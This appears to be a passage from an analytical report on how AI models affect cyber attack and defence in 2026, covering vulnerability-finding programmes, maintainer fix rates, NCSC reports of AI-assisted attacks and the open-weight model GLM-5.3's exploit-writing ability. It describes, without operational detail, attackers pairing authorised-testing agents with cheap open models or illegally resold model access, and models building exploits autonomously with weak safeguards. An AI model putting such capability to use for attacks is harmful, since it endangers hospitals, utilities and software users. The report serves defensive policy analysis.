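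Attackers were already exploiting flaws quickly before the latest models. Assured (2025) quotes an NCSC assessment that the time between disclosure and exploitation "has shrunk to days" and that AI will almost certainly shorten it further. Software companies usually wait about 45 days after releasing a fix before publishing details of the flaw, which gives users time to update. That delay protects users less if a model can work out the details from the fix.

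Some systems are especially hard to protect. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with GCHQ, notes that many utilities and hospitals depend on industrial control systems designed without security in mind. A machine that never gets a security update stays exposed, however quickly the maintainer writes one.

### What defenders have found and fixed

The largest published defensive effort is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

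Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 the partners had confirmed or fixed. Mozilla's results are more complete, as it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model.

Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High-severity or critical flaws |
|---|---|
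| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| Reviewers also confirmed the severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Applying the 62% rate to all 6,202 gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The true number could be lower, because Anthropic says it sends the most severe reports to reviewers first. The 530 reported flaws include about 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking, because the maintainers had asked for reports directly.

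The biggest drop comes at the last step, fixing the flaws, as maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious ones they knew about. Across all severity levels, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

Part of the reason is that maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many reports were recent. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledges a shortage of people to do the work. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

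Companies can fix flaws faster because they can change their own code, while an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project usually has to wait for a volunteer. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that an understaffed project would benefit more from extra people to review and install fixes than from a better model.

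At least some large projects have since begun fixing flaws faster. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month, as Martin reports. Such totals don't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented, because attackers might never have found some of the flaws or had any use for them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

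In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the NCSC had still not seen one, though Horne warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents could come within months.

On 24 November, the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined agent software built for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

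The two November statements may be compatible. The earlier one compared exploitation with the large number of newly discovered flaws. The later one described attacks on weaknesses that the agency said were not new, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between programs. The agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC links the rise to AI quite firmly, since it names the agent tools involved. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. But the published account doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't tell how large the rise was. These tools are also easy to detect, so investigators may be missing quieter attacks that use AI.

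The autumn attacks are stronger evidence of cheap automation than of advanced exploit-writing. The NCSC says the agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. A company that had left a weakness unfixed for years could therefore be attacked successfully even if no model had found a new flaw.

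The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. The agency also considers it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

### What open-weight models change

A company can monitor how people use its closed model and ban attackers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital could search its own software for vulnerabilities without sending private code to an AI company, and a security team could adapt the model to its own systems.

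Open-weight models can also be cheaper. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared the price of 100-million-token attempts at its simulated network attacks. An attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could afford 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek was much weaker on the full network attack, and the extra attempts might not make up for this, but they would help with simpler attacks on many targets.

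GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), raised the strongest concern in autumn 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained the model specifically to find flaws by having it practise security tasks. On 14 August, the company said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

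Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. In their own assessment for Anthropic, published on 29 September, they found that the model could build complete exploits without human help and that its safeguards offered little protection against misuse.

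In one set of tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the gap is small enough to be chance. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, also describes the two as close.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours restricting such models, so its conclusions need outside support. Other testers provide some. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (reported in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (reported in AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was Irregular's best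 result for an open-weight model, but the leading closed models did better. So although GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, it isn't necessarily as good at carrying out a whole attack.

The same skill has defensive uses. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old. Defenders who can't get access to a restricted model can run this one themselves. But an attacker can search the same code and find the same flaws unless maintainers fix them.

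The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the evidence so far weakens the case for banning open models. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But a month is a short time, and investigators can't always tell which model an attacker used. The NCSC has since connected cheap open models in general with the autumn's attacks. That is evidence of misuse, but not of as much damage as criminals would do if they made full use of GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits.

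### How long is the head start?

In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in security skill, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from narrow tasks. The seven-month estimate came from simulated network attacks, and AISI considers it less certain because it used fewer tests.

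CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, released in June. It matched the security skill of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Open-weight developers may therefore catch up faster in security than in general ability.

GLM-5.3 fits the pattern. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, to about 28 August. Selected defenders therefore had about 143 days before anyone could download a model with nearly the same exploit-writing skill.

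In the example above, a flaw that defenders find on the first day gets a fix on day 30, and 93% of the machines have installed it by day 143, when attackers get a comparable model. But a flaw found on day 113 doesn't get a fix until day 143, so every machine is still vulnerable when attackers get their model. The useful part of a head start is therefore shorter than the lag between the models.

The shortage of maintainers further shortens the head start that a restricted release gives defenders. Maintainers would have had to fix about 27 serious open-source flaws a day for 143 days to fix all of the roughly 3,900 that Anthropic expected to confirm. By 22 May, they had fixed 75. A restricted release can give a well-staffed company enough time to repair its own products, but is much less likely to give volunteers enough time to repair everything they maintain.

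Defenders keep some of their advantage when an open-weight model catches up with an older closed one. By the time Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic's approved users already had Claude Mythos 5. If a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one can, and defenders fix those flaws first, an attacker with the weaker model has little left to exploit. But the models may find different flaws, and many of the flaws defenders find stay unfixed for months.

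The lag could also change. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits within five months, but Irregular's results suggest that it was further behind on longer attacks.

### Does AI write safer code?

The balance also depends on how many new flaws programmers and models add. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it predicted that models like Mythos Preview would help produce new software with far fewer security bugs. A model that can find an overflow in someone else's program can, in principle, also check the code it writes before anyone uses it.

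That is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't measure the security of the code that models write. Chen and colleagues' tests of Codex's encryption settings are a poor guide to current models, which have far more security knowledge. But ordinary unit tests still miss many security flaws, so whether AI makes code safer will probably depend on whether developers also reward security and ask the model to look for flaws.

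Even safer code could leave more to attack if AI makes programmers much more productive. If a project gains a steady number of flaws each month and removes a fixed share of those present, the total settles at:

flaws present = new flaws per month / share removed per month

If a project gains ten flaws a month and fixes 5% of its existing flaws each month, the total will settle at 200 flaws. If AI helps its maintainers fix 20% a month instead, the total falls to 50. But if AI also helps them write four times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the project gains 40 flaws a month and the total returns to 200. A model that finds thousands of flaws reduces the total only when people fix them.

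### The short run and the long run

Most of the apparent disagreement about attack and defence comes from people talking about different periods. Chismon expects attackers to benefit more for now, because automatic defence is not ready. Anthropic also sees danger now, while models find flaws quickly but people fix them slowly. In the longer term, it expects better-protected software and much less hacking.

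The NCSC's view that defenders have a structural advantage is consistent with Chismon's warning, because defenders can change the systems they run but need time to learn which changes AI can safely make without human approval. The British government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. Another £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI to search for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

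Better models alone won't give organisations a reason to replace old equipment or install updates. Martin reports that Horne criticised companies for spending decades "doing tech on the cheap", keeping outdated systems and delaying upgrades. The NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often use flaws that already have a fix. To give software makers a stronger incentive to secure their products, the British government plans to consult on making them liable for breaches that insecure products cause.
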